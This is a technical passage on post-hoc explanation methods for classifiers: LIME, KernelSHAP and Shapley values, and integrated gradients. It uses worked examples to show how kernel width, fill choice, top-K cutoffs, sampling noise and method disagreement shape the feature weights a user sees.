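| 0% | 0 | 1 |
| 10% | 0.05 | 0.98 |
| 25% | 0.13 | 0.87 |
| 50% | 0.29 | 0.50 |
| 75% | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| 90% | 0.68 | 0.02 |

How much a copy counts depends only on the number of missing parts, so a copy that lacks a patch of sky counts as much as one that lacks the dog's head.

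For images, the kernel has only a narrow range of distances to weight, because almost every copy lacks roughly half the superpixels. The sample weight only falls from 0.67 to 0.34 as the share of superpixels removed rises from 40% to 60%. So although the L in LIME stands for "local", an image explanation mostly describes how the classifier behaves when about half the picture is missing.

For text, LIME draws the number of deleted words uniformly, so about one copy in ten has lost no more than a tenth of its words. The width matters a great deal here. In one of Mardaoui and Garreau's experiments, the word "came" had a negative weight at a width of about 0.1 and a positive weight at widths above 0.2, so a user would have read it as evidence against the class at the smaller width and for it at the larger ones. Mardaoui and Garreau know of no principled way to choose the width and find the default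 unsatisfactory in many respects.

Tabular data presents the same difficulty. *Regional Explanations* (2026) reports that a slight change of width could greatly change LIME's coefficients on a standard dataset of 1,000 loan applicants with 20 features each. It adds that nobody knows the true local importance in real applications, so the width can't be tuned to match it. Some variants of LIME choose the width automatically. OptiLIME, which is listed in *Which LIME Should I Trust?*, balances the stability of the explanation against how well the surrogate fits. This makes the choice systematic, but a stable, well-fitting surrogate can still explain something other than what the user wanted to know.

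### What the weights approach with many copies

Because the copies are random, the weights vary somewhat between runs. Garreau and Mardaoui prove that they settle down to fixed values as the number of copies grows, and they give a formula for those values. The general formula is complicated, but it becomes simple when the kernel is so wide that every copy counts equally. The weight of region j is then

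$$b_j=\text{mean of } f \text{ with region } j\;-\;\text{mean of } f \text{ without region } j$$

where both means run over all combinations of the other regions.

For a linear classifier, which multiplies each pixel value by a coefficient and adds up the results, the weight is simple at any width. If $\lambda_u$ is the coefficient of pixel u, $x_u$ its value and $\bar x_u$ the fill that replaces it, then

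$$b_j=\sum_{u\in\text{region }j}\lambda_u\,(x_u-\bar x_u)$$

A region of two pixels might have values 0.8 and 0.6 and coefficients 2 and −1. With a black fill (value 0), the region's weight is 1.6 − 0.6 = 1.0. With the region's mean colour of 0.7 as the fill, it is 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3. Both weights are correct because each gives the exact change in output when that fill replaces the region, but both depend on the fill. Garreau and Mardaoui illustrate this with a handwritten digit and a linear model whose largest coefficients lay in the lower right corner. The pixels there were already black, so a black fill gave that region a weight of zero.

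The text version needs a different formula because the copies differ so much in length. A copy that contains one given word has probably kept many others. Suppose a classifier responds only to "host". In a long text, "host" is present in two thirds of the copies that contain some unrelated word, but in only one third of the copies that lack it. Subtracting the mean output without the unrelated word from the mean output with it would therefore give that word a weight of 1/3. The regression corrects for this and gives it a weight close to zero. With a wide kernel and many words, a word's weight is about three times the difference between the mean output when that word is present and the average of these means over all the words.

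For a linear classifier that uses TF-IDF values, Mardaoui and Garreau find

$$b_j\approx 1.36\times\text{coefficient}\times\text{TF-IDF value}$$

The extra factor of 1.36 comes from rescaling the TF-IDF values when words are removed. It is the same for all words, at least if no single word dominates the text, so it doesn't change the ranking. The derivation of the formula assumes a wide kernel, but the formula also matched 100 runs of LIME at the default width on a document with 29 distinct words.

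Both analyses also show that, apart from sampling noise, LIME's explanation of a sum of models is the sum of its explanations of each model, so one can work out explanations of complicated classifiers from those of simple ones. One of their examples is a decision tree that outputs 1 for a restaurant review if it contains "food", or if it contains both "about" and "everything". For a long review with all three words, LIME with a wide kernel gives "food" a weight of 0.7 and the other two words 0.2 each. This ranking is sensible, but none of the three words is necessary, because the output stays at 1 if the user deletes only one of them.

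It is less clear how many copies are needed to get near the limit. The bound in Garreau and Mardaoui's proof exceeds $10^{40}$ copies for an image with 60 superpixels at the default width, even without its constant factors. In their experiments on simple models, though, 1,000 copies came close, so the bound is little guide to the number needed in practice.

Using more copies also doesn't help if the weights they converge to describe the classifier badly. *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (2026) compares LIME with two "anchored" methods, which make the linear explanation satisfy a constraint that LIME's surrogate violates. On all four of its datasets, the anchored methods had a lower error with 100 samples than LIME had with 100,000. On two of them, LIME's error was no lower with 100,000 samples than with 500. The paper uses its own measure of error, and another measure might show a smaller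 gap. But the lack of improvement on those two datasets suggests that most of LIME's error there came from the form of the fit rather than from too few samples.

### Two opposite classifiers with the same weights

The weights can leave out a lot of information about a classifier, as a small example shows. Suppose only three regions of an image matter. The "all-three" classifier outputs 1 if all three are present and 0 otherwise. The "any-one" classifier outputs 1 if at least one is present and 0 otherwise. The original image contains all three, so both output 1.

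There are eight ways of keeping or removing the three regions. With a wide kernel, all eight count equally:

- For the all-three classifier, consider the four combinations that include region 1. One of them contains all three regions, so the mean output is 1/4. Without region 1, the output is always 0. The weight is 1/4 − 0 = 1/4.
- For the any-one classifier, the output is always 1 when region 1 is present. Of the four combinations without it, three contain another of the regions, so the mean is 3/4. The weight is 1 − 3/4 = 1/4.

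By symmetry, every region has a weight of 1/4 under both classifiers, so a crop or bar chart of the explanation would look the same for both. It would not show that each region is necessary but not sufficient for the all-three classifier, and sufficient but not necessary for the any-one classifier.

The surrogates themselves differ only in their constant term $b_0$, which is −1/4 for the all-three classifier and 1/2 for the any-one classifier:

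| Regions present | All-three classifier | Its surrogate | Any-one classifier | Its surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.25 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.25 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.50 | 1 | 1.25 |

The prediction to be explained is the output of 1 for the original image, but one surrogate gives 0.50 and the other 1.25. A reader could tell the two classifiers apart by the constant, but the usual displays leave it out.

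The quality of the fit doesn't distinguish the two classifiers either. The all-three classifier outputs 1 for one combination in eight, so its output has a variance of 1/8 × 7/8 = 7/64. Each region's term in the surrogate contributes $(1/4)^2\times 1/4=1/64$, so the three together contribute 3/64. The surrogate therefore reproduces 3/7 of the variation, an R² of about 0.43. The any-one classifier has the same variance and coefficients, and therefore the same R². Ribeiro and colleagues point out that one can use the altered copies to estimate how faithful the surrogate is, and show the user this estimate. An R² of 0.43 would usefully warn the user that the weights leave something out, but it wouldn't show what is missing.

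The default kernel favours copies near the original, but for images this barely separates the two cases. By Garreau and Mardaoui's formulas, in an image with 60 superpixels of which three matter, each of the three gets a weight of about 0.26 from the all-three classifier and 0.24 from the any-one classifier. If the image had only three superpixels in total, the weights would be 0.55 and 0.0004, because many of the copies would be close to the original, but photographs are not divided into so few parts in practice. In a long text with three such words, the same kind of calculation gives about 0.43 and 0.17 at the default width, so the text version separates the two classifiers to some extent. Even so, a user sees only one explanation, and a weight of 0.17 could just as well belong to a word that adds 0.17 to the probability whatever else is present.

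The weights shrink quickly as the classifier depends on more regions. Garreau and Mardaoui showed with their shape detector that if p regions must all be present, each has a wide-kernel weight of $1/2^{p-1}$. The weights are the same if any one of the p regions is enough. The fit has $R^2=p/(2^p-1)$. With five such regions, each gets a weight of 1/16 and the R² is 0.16. With ten, each gets 0.002 and the R² is 0.01. An explanation could therefore make all ten regions look negligible even when the classifier depends entirely on them together.

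### Shapley values

Shapley values, which Štrumbelj and Kononenko had already used for explanations, average over the orders in which the parts could arrive. If f(S) is the output when only the parts in S are present, the Shapley value of part i is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\not\ni i}\frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[f(S\cup\{i\})-f(S)\bigr]$$

The term in square brackets is the change in output from adding part i to the parts in S, and the fraction is the probability that exactly those parts come before i in a random order.

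The all-three classifier's output jumps from 0 to 1 when the last of the three regions is added. Each region comes last in two of the six orders, so its Shapley value is 1/3. The any-one classifier's output jumps when the first region is added, and each region comes first in two of the six orders, so its value is again 1/3. These Shapley values are larger than LIME's weights, but they don't distinguish the two classifiers either.

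Calculating them directly takes $2^d$ outputs, about $10^{18}$ for an image with 60 superpixels. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, by Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee, shows that a regression like LIME's can produce them instead. Its method, KernelSHAP, drops the penalty for complexity and replaces LIME's kernel with

$$\pi(z)=\frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{k}\,k\,(d-k)}$$

where k is the number of parts still present. For an input with ten parts, a copy that lacks one part has a sample weight of 0.1, and so does a copy that has only one part left. A copy with half its parts has 0.0014. LIME's default kernel gives the same three copies 0.98, 0.02 and 0.50. At k = 0 and k = d the Shapley kernel is infinite, which forces the surrogate to match the classifier exactly on the empty input and on the original.

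This regression gives the exact Shapley values when it uses all possible copies, but in practice it uses a sample and gives an estimate. In Lundberg and Lee's tests on two decision trees, it needed fewer queries for an accurate estimate than earlier methods that sampled orders. LIME's weights could differ considerably from the Shapley values in the same tests. For models built from decision trees, TreeSHAP uses the structure of the trees to compute the exact values without sampling.

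### One regression, several questions

*Explaining by Removing* (2020) generalises this result. It shows that several well-known ways of scoring parts are the same linear regression with different sample weights. Applied to the three-region example, they give:

| Copies that count | What a region's weight measures | All-three | Any-one |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original and copies lacking one part | Drop in output when the region alone disappears | 1 | 0 |
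| The empty input and copies with one part | Rise in output when the region alone appears | 0 | 1 |
| All copies equally | Mean output with the region minus mean output without it | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| All copies, with the Shapley kernel | Average contribution over all orders | 1/3 | 1/3 |

The top two rows separate the classifiers perfectly, because they test necessity and sufficiency directly. The averages mix the two, which is useful because an average over many combinations still gives some credit to parts that duplicate each other, as in "1 OR 1". However, the average no longer shows whether those parts were necessary, sufficient or a bit of both.

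The equal weighting in the third row gives what game theory calls the Banzhaf value, which originated as a measure of voting power. So LIME for images, with a wide kernel, estimates Banzhaf values, while KernelSHAP estimates Shapley values. This difference has consequences, though it is smaller than the two methods' reputations suggest.

### What LIME and KernelSHAP guarantee

LIME guarantees only that its surrogate has the smallest weighted error on the copies it drew, within the limits of the penalty. KernelSHAP's surrogate also meets three conditions, provided the regression uses all possible copies:

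- **Local accuracy**: the constant and the weights add up to the classifier's output for the original input.
- **Missingness**: a part that was absent from the original has a weight of zero.
- **Consistency**: if the classifier changes so that a part's contribution rises or stays the same in every combination, the part's weight does not fall.

Lundberg and Lee prove that the Shapley values are the only weights of this linear form that meet all three conditions. *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025), a thesis on their paper, reformulates some of the definitions and gives formal proofs of both this result and the one about the kernel. The wide-kernel version of LIME fails only one of the conditions, local accuracy. In the three-region example, its weights sum to 3/4, whereas Shapley values always sum to the full change in output between the empty and the full image,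 which is 1 here.

This can change the ranking. Suppose a classifier's output is 0.1 if region A is present, plus 0.9 if five other regions are all present. LIME with a wide kernel gives A a weight of 0.1 and each of the five a weight of 0.9/16, or about 0.06. The Shapley values are 0.1 for A and 0.18 for each of the five. A display of the single most important region would show A under LIME and one of the five under Shapley values. The Shapley ranking seems better here, since the five regions are responsible for nine tenths of the output. But showing only one of the five would also mislead, because that region adds nothing to the output without the other four.

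The two methods also respond differently to how the user divides the image. Suppose a classifier needs all of a shape that covers four superpixels. LIME gives each superpixel a weight of 1/8, and the Shapley value of each is 1/4. If the user merges two of them, LIME's weight for the merged region is 1/4, the sum of the two old weights, but the weights of the other two regions double to 1/4. All three Shapley values become 1/3, so the merged region gets a third less than its two parts had together. *Explaining by Removing* recommends Shapley values as the most complete of these scores because they divide up the whole output, but concedes that the best property may depend on the use.

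Lundberg and Lee also argue that Shapley values agree with human intuition. They described a sickness score to 30 people recruited online. The score was 5 for a patient with only a fever or only a cough, 2 for a patient with both and 0 for a patient with neither. The participants divided the credit for a score of 2 between the two symptoms. Each symptom adds 5 if counted first and subtracts 3 if counted second, so its Shapley value is the average, 1. In this task and a similar one about prize money, people's answers agreed much better with the Shapley values than with the weights from LIME or DeepLIFT, another explanation method.

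However, the task favours this result, because asking to divide up a total already assumes shares that add up to it. If the patient's fever went away, the score would rise from 2 to 5, so someone who wants to know how the fever affects this patient's score might reasonably prefer a weight of −3.

Local accuracy also does not mean that the surrogate correctly predicts the classifier's output when a part is removed. In the three-region example, the Shapley surrogate predicts an output of 2/3 after one region is removed, but the actual output is 0 for the all-three classifier and 1 for the any-one classifier. In both cases, it would be wrong to read a weight of 1/3 as the amount by which the probability would fall without that region.

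The proof of uniqueness also assumes a definition of what it means for a part to be absent, so KernelSHAP needs a fill for images just as LIME does. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of the mathematics behind these methods, Sarpong and Commey (2026) say that how to represent missing features is often the most consequential choice in a Shapley explanation. Two correct sets of Shapley values for the same prediction can disagree if one replaces missing features with fixed values and the other averages over values that typically occur with the remaining features.

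### Weights from gradients

If the classifier is a neural network and its internals are accessible, the gradient provides weights with much less computation. Baehrens and colleagues used this method, which takes a single backward pass through the network. Its weakness is that the gradient is small where the output has levelled off, even if the feature has raised the output a lot. Sarpong and Commey illustrate this with the function $f(x)=1-e^{-5x}$ at x = 1. The output there is 0.993 higher than at x = 0, but the gradient is only 0.034, so the feature seems almost irrelevant.

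Integrated gradients, a method from 2017, avoids this by starting from a baseline input x′, such as a black image, and changing it gradually into the original x. It averages the gradient along the way and multiplies by the total change in each feature:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i=(x_i-x_i')\int_0^1\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\bigl(x'+\alpha(x-x')\bigr)\,d\alpha$$

In the example, this recovers the full 0.993. In general, the values add up to the difference between the classifier's outputs for the original input and the baseline, so integrated gradients has a property similar to local accuracy.

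The three-region example also applies here if each region can fade in gradually from 0 (baseline) to 1 (original). A smooth all-three classifier is $x_1x_2x_3$, and a smooth any-one classifier is $1-(1-x_1)(1-x_2)(1-x_3)$. At the original image, each region's gradient is 1 for the all-three classifier and 0 for the any-one classifier, the same as the effect of removing that region alone. Integrated gradients gives each region $\int_0^1\alpha^2\,d\alpha=1/3$ for the all-three classifier and $\int_0^1(1-\alpha)^2\,d\alpha=1/3$ for the any-one classifier, the same as the Shapley values. Averaging over a path therefore fixes the levelling-off problem but, like averaging over combinations, removes the distinction between necessary and sufficient regions.

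The choice of baseline matters as much as the choice of fill does in LIME. Sarpong and Commey use the function $x_1x_2$ at (1, 1) as an example. With a baseline of (0, 0), each feature gets a weight of 1/2. With a baseline of (1, 0), the first feature gets 0 and the second gets 1, because only the second differs from its baseline value.

Grad-CAM, a popular method for image networks, uses gradients differently. The last convolutional layer of a network produces a stack of coarse maps, each showing where in the image some pattern occurs. Grad-CAM multiplies each map by the average gradient of the class score with respect to that map, adds the maps together and sets negative values to zero. The result is a blurry heat map of the regions that support the class. Grad-CAM doesn't need superpixels or altered copies of the image, but its values don't add up to the network's output, and it leaves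 out evidence against the class.

For a linear classifier, LIME's weight for a region equals the sum of the integrated gradients of its pixels, if integrated gradients uses LIME's fill as its baseline. Garreau and Mardaoui tested how far this carries over to neural networks. For 1,000 images per network, they listed the five regions each method weighted highest, then divided the number of regions on both lists by the number on at least one. Two random sets of five from 60 regions would score about 0.05.

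| Network | Images | Layers | Overlap of the top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple network | Small (32 × 32 pixels) | 1 | 0.99 |
| Convolutional network | Small | 4 | 0.81 |
| Convolutional network | Small | 8 | 0.75 |
| Convolutional network | Small | 12 | 0.71 |
| MobileNetV2 | Photographs | 88 | 0.43 |
| DenseNet121 | Photographs | 121 | 0.42 |
| InceptionV3 | Photographs | 159 | 0.35 |

An overlap of 0.35 means that the two lists typically share two or three of their five regions, far more than expected by chance. Where the lists differed, the regions were often close together in the picture. But switching from one method to the other would still change about half of the displayed regions, even with the same network, photograph and superpixels. The weights differed more than the lists did.

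Integrated gradients took 20 gradient calculations per image, compared with 1,000 queries for LIME, so it can replace LIME with less computation if the network is fairly smooth. It is useless for a random forest, whose output changes only in steps, because the gradient between steps is zero and every weight is therefore zero too.

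## Choosing which features to show, and why the choice varies

LIME gives every word or region a weight, but the reader sees only a few of them. Whoever sets up the display decides how many to show, whether to include evidence against the class, and which class to explain. These decisions can change the list even when the classifier and the weights stay the same. The weights also vary with chance, the settings and the choice of method.

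### Where to cut the list

Suppose ten words in a long post have the following weights for a class, and all other words have a weight of zero:

0.20, 0.12, 0.11, 0.10, 0.10, 0.09, 0.09, 0.08, 0.06, 0.05

The weights add up to 1.00. A display with K = 5 shows the first five words, which account for 63% of the total. The five hidden words account for 37%, almost twice as much as the top word. Covering 80% would take seven words. In another post, a single word might account for 80%. A fixed K hides this difference unless the display also gives the share of the total it covers.

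The cut also falls where the weights are hard to tell apart. If LIME underestimates the fifth word by 0.02, that word's weight drops to 0.08 and a word with 0.09 takes its place. If every weight could be off by up to 0.02 in either direction, only the first word would be certain to make the list, and at least seven others could take one of the remaining four places. If the errors are random and independent, with a standard deviation of 0.02, each of the two words with a weight of 0.10 misses the list in roughly four runs out of ten.

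K can even change the displayed weights, because LIME refits the surrogate using only the chosen words. In text, copies that keep one word tend to keep others too, so the refit adds part of the hidden words' effect to the displayed weights. With a wide kernel, the correlation between the presence of any two words in a long post is about 1/3. Each of five displayed words then gains (1/3)/(1 + 4/3) = 1/7 of the hidden words' total weight. In the example, this adds about 0.05 to each displayed weight, raising the top word from 0.20 to 0.25 and the sum of all five from 0.63 to 0.89. This effect is largely absent for images because LIME removes each region independently of the others.

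Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists in technology and finance for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. Twenty-one called the set of top features the most critical information in an explanation, and they typically looked at the top five to ten.

### Evidence against the class

Suppose the post also contains two words that count against the class, with weights of −0.30 and −0.15. Ranking by size regardless of sign gives a new top five of −0.30, 0.20, −0.15, 0.12 and 0.11. Ranking only the positive weights gives the same five words as before, so a positive-only display doesn't change. But the sum of all the weights has fallen from 1.00 to 0.55. If the surrogate's constant is zero and its fit is good, the classifier was nearly certain about the first post and close to undecided about the second.

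The problem affects LIME's crops more than its word lists, which usually include words with negative weights. Dropping the signs altogether would be worse. One of the data scientists had seen two explanations of the same prediction, the denial of a loan. A bankruptcy counted towards the denial in the first and against it in the second. Without signs, the two explanations would have looked alike, although the data scientist would have trusted the prediction only with the first.

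Displays also usually leave out the surrogate's constant and its fit, R². A reader who has the constant and all the weights can add them up and compare the sum with the classifier's probability. If the sum is 1.00 and the classifier gave 0.70, the weights misdescribe the prediction they are supposed to explain. R² matters because software can rank parts even when the surrogate has captured almost nothing of the classifier's behavior. Tan, Tian and Li (2023), in *GLIME*, found R² values close to zero when they ran LIME on photographs with a narrow kernel. The surrogate's output barely changed with which regions were present, but a crop made from its top regions would have looked like any other LIME explanation.

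### One class or a contrast between two

An explanation of one class can be misleading if the explanation of another class would look the same. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) shows two maps of the same picture of a dog, one highlighting the evidence for "Siberian husky" and the other the evidence for "transverse flute", and they look essentially identical. Someone who saw only the husky map could conclude that the network has learned to recognise huskies. Rudin therefore criticises demonstrating explanation methods only on the correct class, because the reader would not notice if the maps were identical for every class and the classifier were always wrong.

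The network may have treated the two classes in the example differently. Suppose three regions have weights of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.10 for "husky", and 0.010, 0.006 and 0.002 for "flute". If the software scales each map's colours to that map's own maximum, the two maps will look identical, although every region matters 50 times more for "husky". Showing the weights as numbers, or using one colour scale for both maps, would make the difference visible.

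Separate maps for each class work better when the classes belong to different objects. *RISE* (2018) describes a method that estimates each pixel's importance from randomly masked copies of an image. For a photograph containing a bird and a person, the method's maps for "bird" and "person" highlight different parts of the picture.

When two classes compete for the same object, as with the two kinds of guitar, the contrast between them is more useful. LIME can calculate it without extra queries, because the classifier returns the probabilities of all classes for every copy. Since LIME's explanations of separate models add up, the contrast is one set of weights minus the other. Suppose a guitar's fretboard has a weight of 0.20 for "electric guitar" and 0.19 for "acoustic guitar", while its body has 0.10 and 0.02. The fretboard comes first in the explanation of "electric guitar", but the body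 comes first in the contrast, with 0.08 against 0.01. The subtraction has to use the full sets of weights, since a region missing from one class's top-K list may still have a considerable weight for that class.

### Sampling noise

Even with all these choices fixed, LIME can give a different list each time because it removes parts at random. *BayLIME* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2020) reports three LIME explanations of an image network's prediction "Bernese mountain dog". Each used 100 altered copies of the image, about as many as the researchers' computer could process in 20 seconds. The four regions that counted most towards the prediction, and the four that counted most against it, differed noticeably between runs.

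More copies reduce the noise, but a user doesn't know in advance how many are enough. Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021), in *S-LIME*, let a statistical test decide. LIME's selection step adds features one at a time, always taking the one most correlated with whatever the previous ones have left unexplained. Before S-LIME accepts a feature, it tests whether that feature would probably beat the runner-up again in a fresh set of copies. If not, it estimates how many copies the test needs, draws more and starts again:

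$$n'=n\left(\frac{Z_\alpha}{Z_p}\right)^2$$

Here n is the current number of copies, $Z_p$ measures how clear the lead is, and $Z_\alpha$ is the required value, 1.645 for 95% confidence. Suppose 1,000 copies give the errors of 0.02 assumed above. For a word with a weight of 0.10 and one with 0.09, $Z_p$ is then only 0.25, so the formula gives about 43,000 copies. No number of copies can separate the two words that both have a weight of 0.10, so S-LIME also needs an upper limit on the number of copies.

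Zhou and colleagues measured stability by the overlap of the top five features between pairs of runs, using the same formula that Garreau and Mardaoui used when comparing LIME with integrated gradients. For a tumour classifier, S-LIME raised the overlap from 0.59 to 0.85. For a neural network that predicted sepsis from hospital records, the overlap rose from 0.26 to 1.00 for one patient and from 0.18 to 0.78 for another. An overlap of 0.26 means that two runs typically shared only about two of their five features.

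These gains are large, but LIME used only 1,000 copies, while S-LIME could use up to 10,000 for the tumour classifier and 100,000 for the sepsis network. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much of the gain came from the test itself. All the data were numerical, so it also doesn't show how large the gain would be for words or superpixels.

BayLIME steadies the explanation by combining the new estimate with earlier knowledge, called a prior. The prior could come from explanations of similar inputs or from another method. In the simplest case, with one numerical feature and n copies that count equally, the result is

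$$\text{weight}=\frac{\lambda}{\lambda+\alpha n}\times\text{prior}+\frac{\alpha n}{\lambda+\alpha n}\times\text{new estimate}$$

where λ expresses confidence in the prior and α the precision of the new data. Suppose the prior is 0.05, the new estimate is 0.11 and n is 100. If λ/α is 20, the prior counts for one sixth and the weight is 0.10. If λ/α is 200, the prior counts for two thirds and the weight is 0.07.

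Over 200 repeated runs, BayLIME's rankings agreed with one another more than LIME's did when BayLIME had an informative prior. Without one, its stability was indistinguishable from LIME's. Part of the gain is automatic, because the prior is the same in every run. A user who trusted the prior completely would get perfectly stable explanations that ignored the classifier. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that a bad prior could make explanations "consistently and robustly bad".

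They therefore also tested whether a prior could make explanations more accurate. They used two traffic-sign networks with a hidden backdoor, which makes a network misclassify any image containing a small trigger pattern. The prior came from a tool that tries to reconstruct the trigger. BayLIME's overlap with the true trigger area was 0.406 for one network and 0.637 for the other, compared with 0.385 and 0.599 for LIME. The tool's own overlap was only 0.000 and 0.150, so even a poor prior helped a little.

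Tan and colleagues changed how LIME draws its copies. Their GLIME-Binomial draws distant copies less often and counts all copies equally, whereas LIME gives distant copies a low sample weight. With enough copies, the two methods' explanations approach the same weights. GLIME-Gauss, another version, adds random noise to the image instead of removing regions. On 100 photographs, LIME's top 20 regions overlapped by only about 0.4 between runs, even with more than 2,000 copies. Both versions of GLIME gave stable explanations with 200 to 400 copies.

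LIME's low score is due in large part to the settings. Tan and colleagues combined the default kernel width of 0.25 with Euclidean distance, while the software's default is cosine distance. In an image with 20 regions, a copy that lacks half of them then has a sample weight of about $10^{-70}$, compared with 0.50 under the software's default. With sample weights this small, the ridge regression's penalty dominates and pulls all the coefficients towards zero.

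The same width makes GLIME-Binomial's success doubtful. By its own formula, it keeps each region with probability $1/(1+e^{-1/\sigma^2})$, where σ is the width. At a width of 0.25, it removes a region about once in nine million draws. For an image with 50 regions and 1,024 copies, that amounts to one removed region in about 170 complete explanations. Almost every copy is then the intact photograph, which contains no information about which regions matter. The overlap of the top 20 with 1,024 copies fits this suspicion:

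| Kernel width | Share of regions removed, by the formula | GLIME-Binomial | GLIME-Gauss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.00001% | 0.998 | 0.911 |
| 0.5 | 1.8% | 0.772 | 0.912 |
| 1 | 27% | 0.725 | 0.915 |
| 5 | 49% | 0.661 | 0.910 |

GLIME-Binomial becomes less stable as it removes more regions. GLIME-Gauss is more convincing because it is about equally stable at every width, but its weights measure the effect of noise rather than the effect of removing a region.

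### Kernel width

None of this settles which kernel width to use. In Mardaoui and Garreau's experiment, the weight of the word "came" changed sign with the width, and more copies would only make each of the conflicting weights more precise. A display that shows only positive weights would leave the word out at the smaller width and might show it at the larger ones. At some width in between, the weight would be zero and the word would drop out of any top-K list.

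Zhao and colleagues compared explanations for 5,000 random pairs of widths and found that an informative prior made them less sensitive to the width. This result has the same limitation as before, since the prior doesn't depend on the width. For ordinary LIME, they say the best available strategy is to try several widths and see whether the explanations make sense. But users who do this will tend to pick the explanation that matches their expectations, which makes the display less likely to reveal a shortcut. It would be safer to show the results for several widths and mark the words whose weights change sign.

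### Disagreement between methods

Of the 25 data scientists whom Krishna and colleagues interviewed, 22 said they almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. They minded if the methods gave different top features, ordered them differently or gave them different signs, but they didn't mind different weights, because LIME's coefficients and Shapley values are on different scales.

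Krishna and colleagues turned these complaints into six measures. Four of them compare top-K lists. Suppose one method lists host (+), posting (+), god (−), edu (+) and NNTP (+), in that order, and another lists posting (+), host (+), god (−), edu (−) and bible (−). The scores are:

| Measure | What counts as a match | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | The word is on both lists | 4/5 = 0.8 |
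| Sign agreement | It also has the same sign | 3/5 = 0.6 |
| Rank agreement | It is on both lists in the same position | 2/5 = 0.4 |
| Signed rank agreement | It has the same position and the same sign | 1/5 = 0.2 |

The other two measures compare how both methods order a set of features the user chooses. The first is the rank correlation, and the second is the share of pairs of features that both methods put in the same order. The second would suit a user who mainly wants to know whether salary matters more than credit score.

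They then compared LIME, KernelSHAP and four gradient-based methods on several kinds of data. They used enough copies that adding more would barely change the explanations, so sampling noise can't explain much of the disagreement. For a neural network that sorted news texts by topic, they compared the top 11 words, a quarter of the average text. Rank agreement was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods. Two random rankings of 44 words would score about 0.02, so the methods agreed more than they would by chance, but they rarely put the same word in the same place. LIME's rank correlation with the other methods was mostly between 0.4 and 0.6, and KernelSHAP's was between 0.2 and 0.4.

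On photographs, by contrast, LIME and KernelSHAP agreed well, with a feature agreement of 0.95 and a rank agreement of 0.85. Both ranked regions from an existing set of object outlines, which probably gave them few regions to rank. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image, ranked individual pixels and had a correlation of 0.001. How much two methods agree therefore seems to depend heavily on what they rank.

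To see how people deal with disagreement, Krishna and colleagues showed pairs of conflicting explanations to another 25 people, about half of them from industry. The participants often preferred a method because of its theory or publication date (33%), or because its explanation matched their intuition better (32%). Neither reason shows that the explanation describes the classifier correctly, and relying on intuition favours explanations that look sensible.

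In this study's best-known result, 12 of the 14 participants who had encountered such disagreements at work (86%) either gave a personal rule of thumb for resolving them or had no way to do so. The other two suggested measuring faithfulness. The study shows that experienced users can be unsure how to resolve disagreements, but a sample of 14 gives only a rough idea of how many are.

Sarpong and Commey reply that many of these disagreements are unsurprising because the methods calculate different quantities. They propose checking four things in order:

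1. Do both methods explain the same output, using the same parts?
2. Do they use the same baseline and the same definition of a missing feature?
3. How large is each method's approximation error, compared with a run that uses more samples?
4. If all of this matches, do the methods still disagree?

They count a disagreement as substantive only if it remains after all four steps. This is good advice for researchers, but it doesn't help a reader who sees two different lists headed "most important words" and needs to know which question each list answers.

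More recent work looks for the causes of disagreement or tries to avoid it. *GRANITE* (2026) traces disagreement to how methods handle missing features and interactions between features, then searches for groups of inputs for which the explanations agree. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) trained the classifier itself so that explanation methods would agree more. That produces a different classifier, and agreement is weak evidence that the explanations are accurate. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026), which studies flood detection in satellite radar images, warns that methods in close agreement "can still be jointly wrong". For example, LIME and KernelSHAP could both respond to the same conspicuous fill.

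### When the explainer has an interest in the result

A developer looking for faults in a classifier can run several methods and learn from the differences. But a bank may have to explain a rejected loan application to a customer who could contest it. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) argue in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* that the bank then has an incentive to give an explanation nobody can challenge, and none to reveal how its system really works. The freedom described above lets the bank choose such an explanation.

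The ten-word example shows how easy this could be. Suppose one of the two words with a weight of 0.10 is the name of the customer's neighbourhood, which the bank would rather not mention. The bank could leave it out by setting K to 3. It could also keep K at 5 and run LIME again, since with the assumed errors the word drops off the list in about four runs out of ten. Three more runs give a better than 75% chance of at least one list without it. The bank could also try other kernel widths or another method, and any of these lists would be the genuine output of a standard procedure.

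Bordt and colleagues list four things that the provider of an explanation can choose: the method, its settings, the classifier and, for some methods, the reference data. Their experiments used tables of data, where they found that:

- four methods gave markedly different explanations of the same prediction about a person's income;
- a linear model and a random forest agreed on 94% of their predictions, but their Shapley explanations could differ even where they agreed;
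- in a made-up dataset with two groups of people, using one group instead of both as reference data moved almost all the credit from one feature to another.

They argue that a complicated model has no single true reason for a decision, so no examiner can settle which of these explanations is correct. This goes a little too far, because whether removing a given word changes the decision is a factual question once everyone agrees on what removal means. But a list of weights doesn't directly show whether the decision would change, and many different lists are compatible with the same result.

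One possible reply is to require full reporting. In July 2026, Sarpong and Commey proposed a checklist of ten items for studies that use feature weights:

- **The question:** the model and the output explained, what counts as a feature and how the display alters the weights, and the baseline.
- **The method:** how it represents missing features, how it samples, which mathematical guarantees it has, and the number of samples, random seeds and uncertainty.
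- **The evidence:** a check that the explanation depends on what the model learned, measurements of faithfulness and stability, and the known weaknesses that apply.

The checklist's display item covers whether the weights are signed, clipped or thresholded, which would reveal when a crop shows only regions with positive weights. The checklist doesn't explicitly include K, the surrogate's constant or the share of the total weight shown, though all three would be easy to add. Sarpong and Commey present it as a proposal, not an agreed standard.

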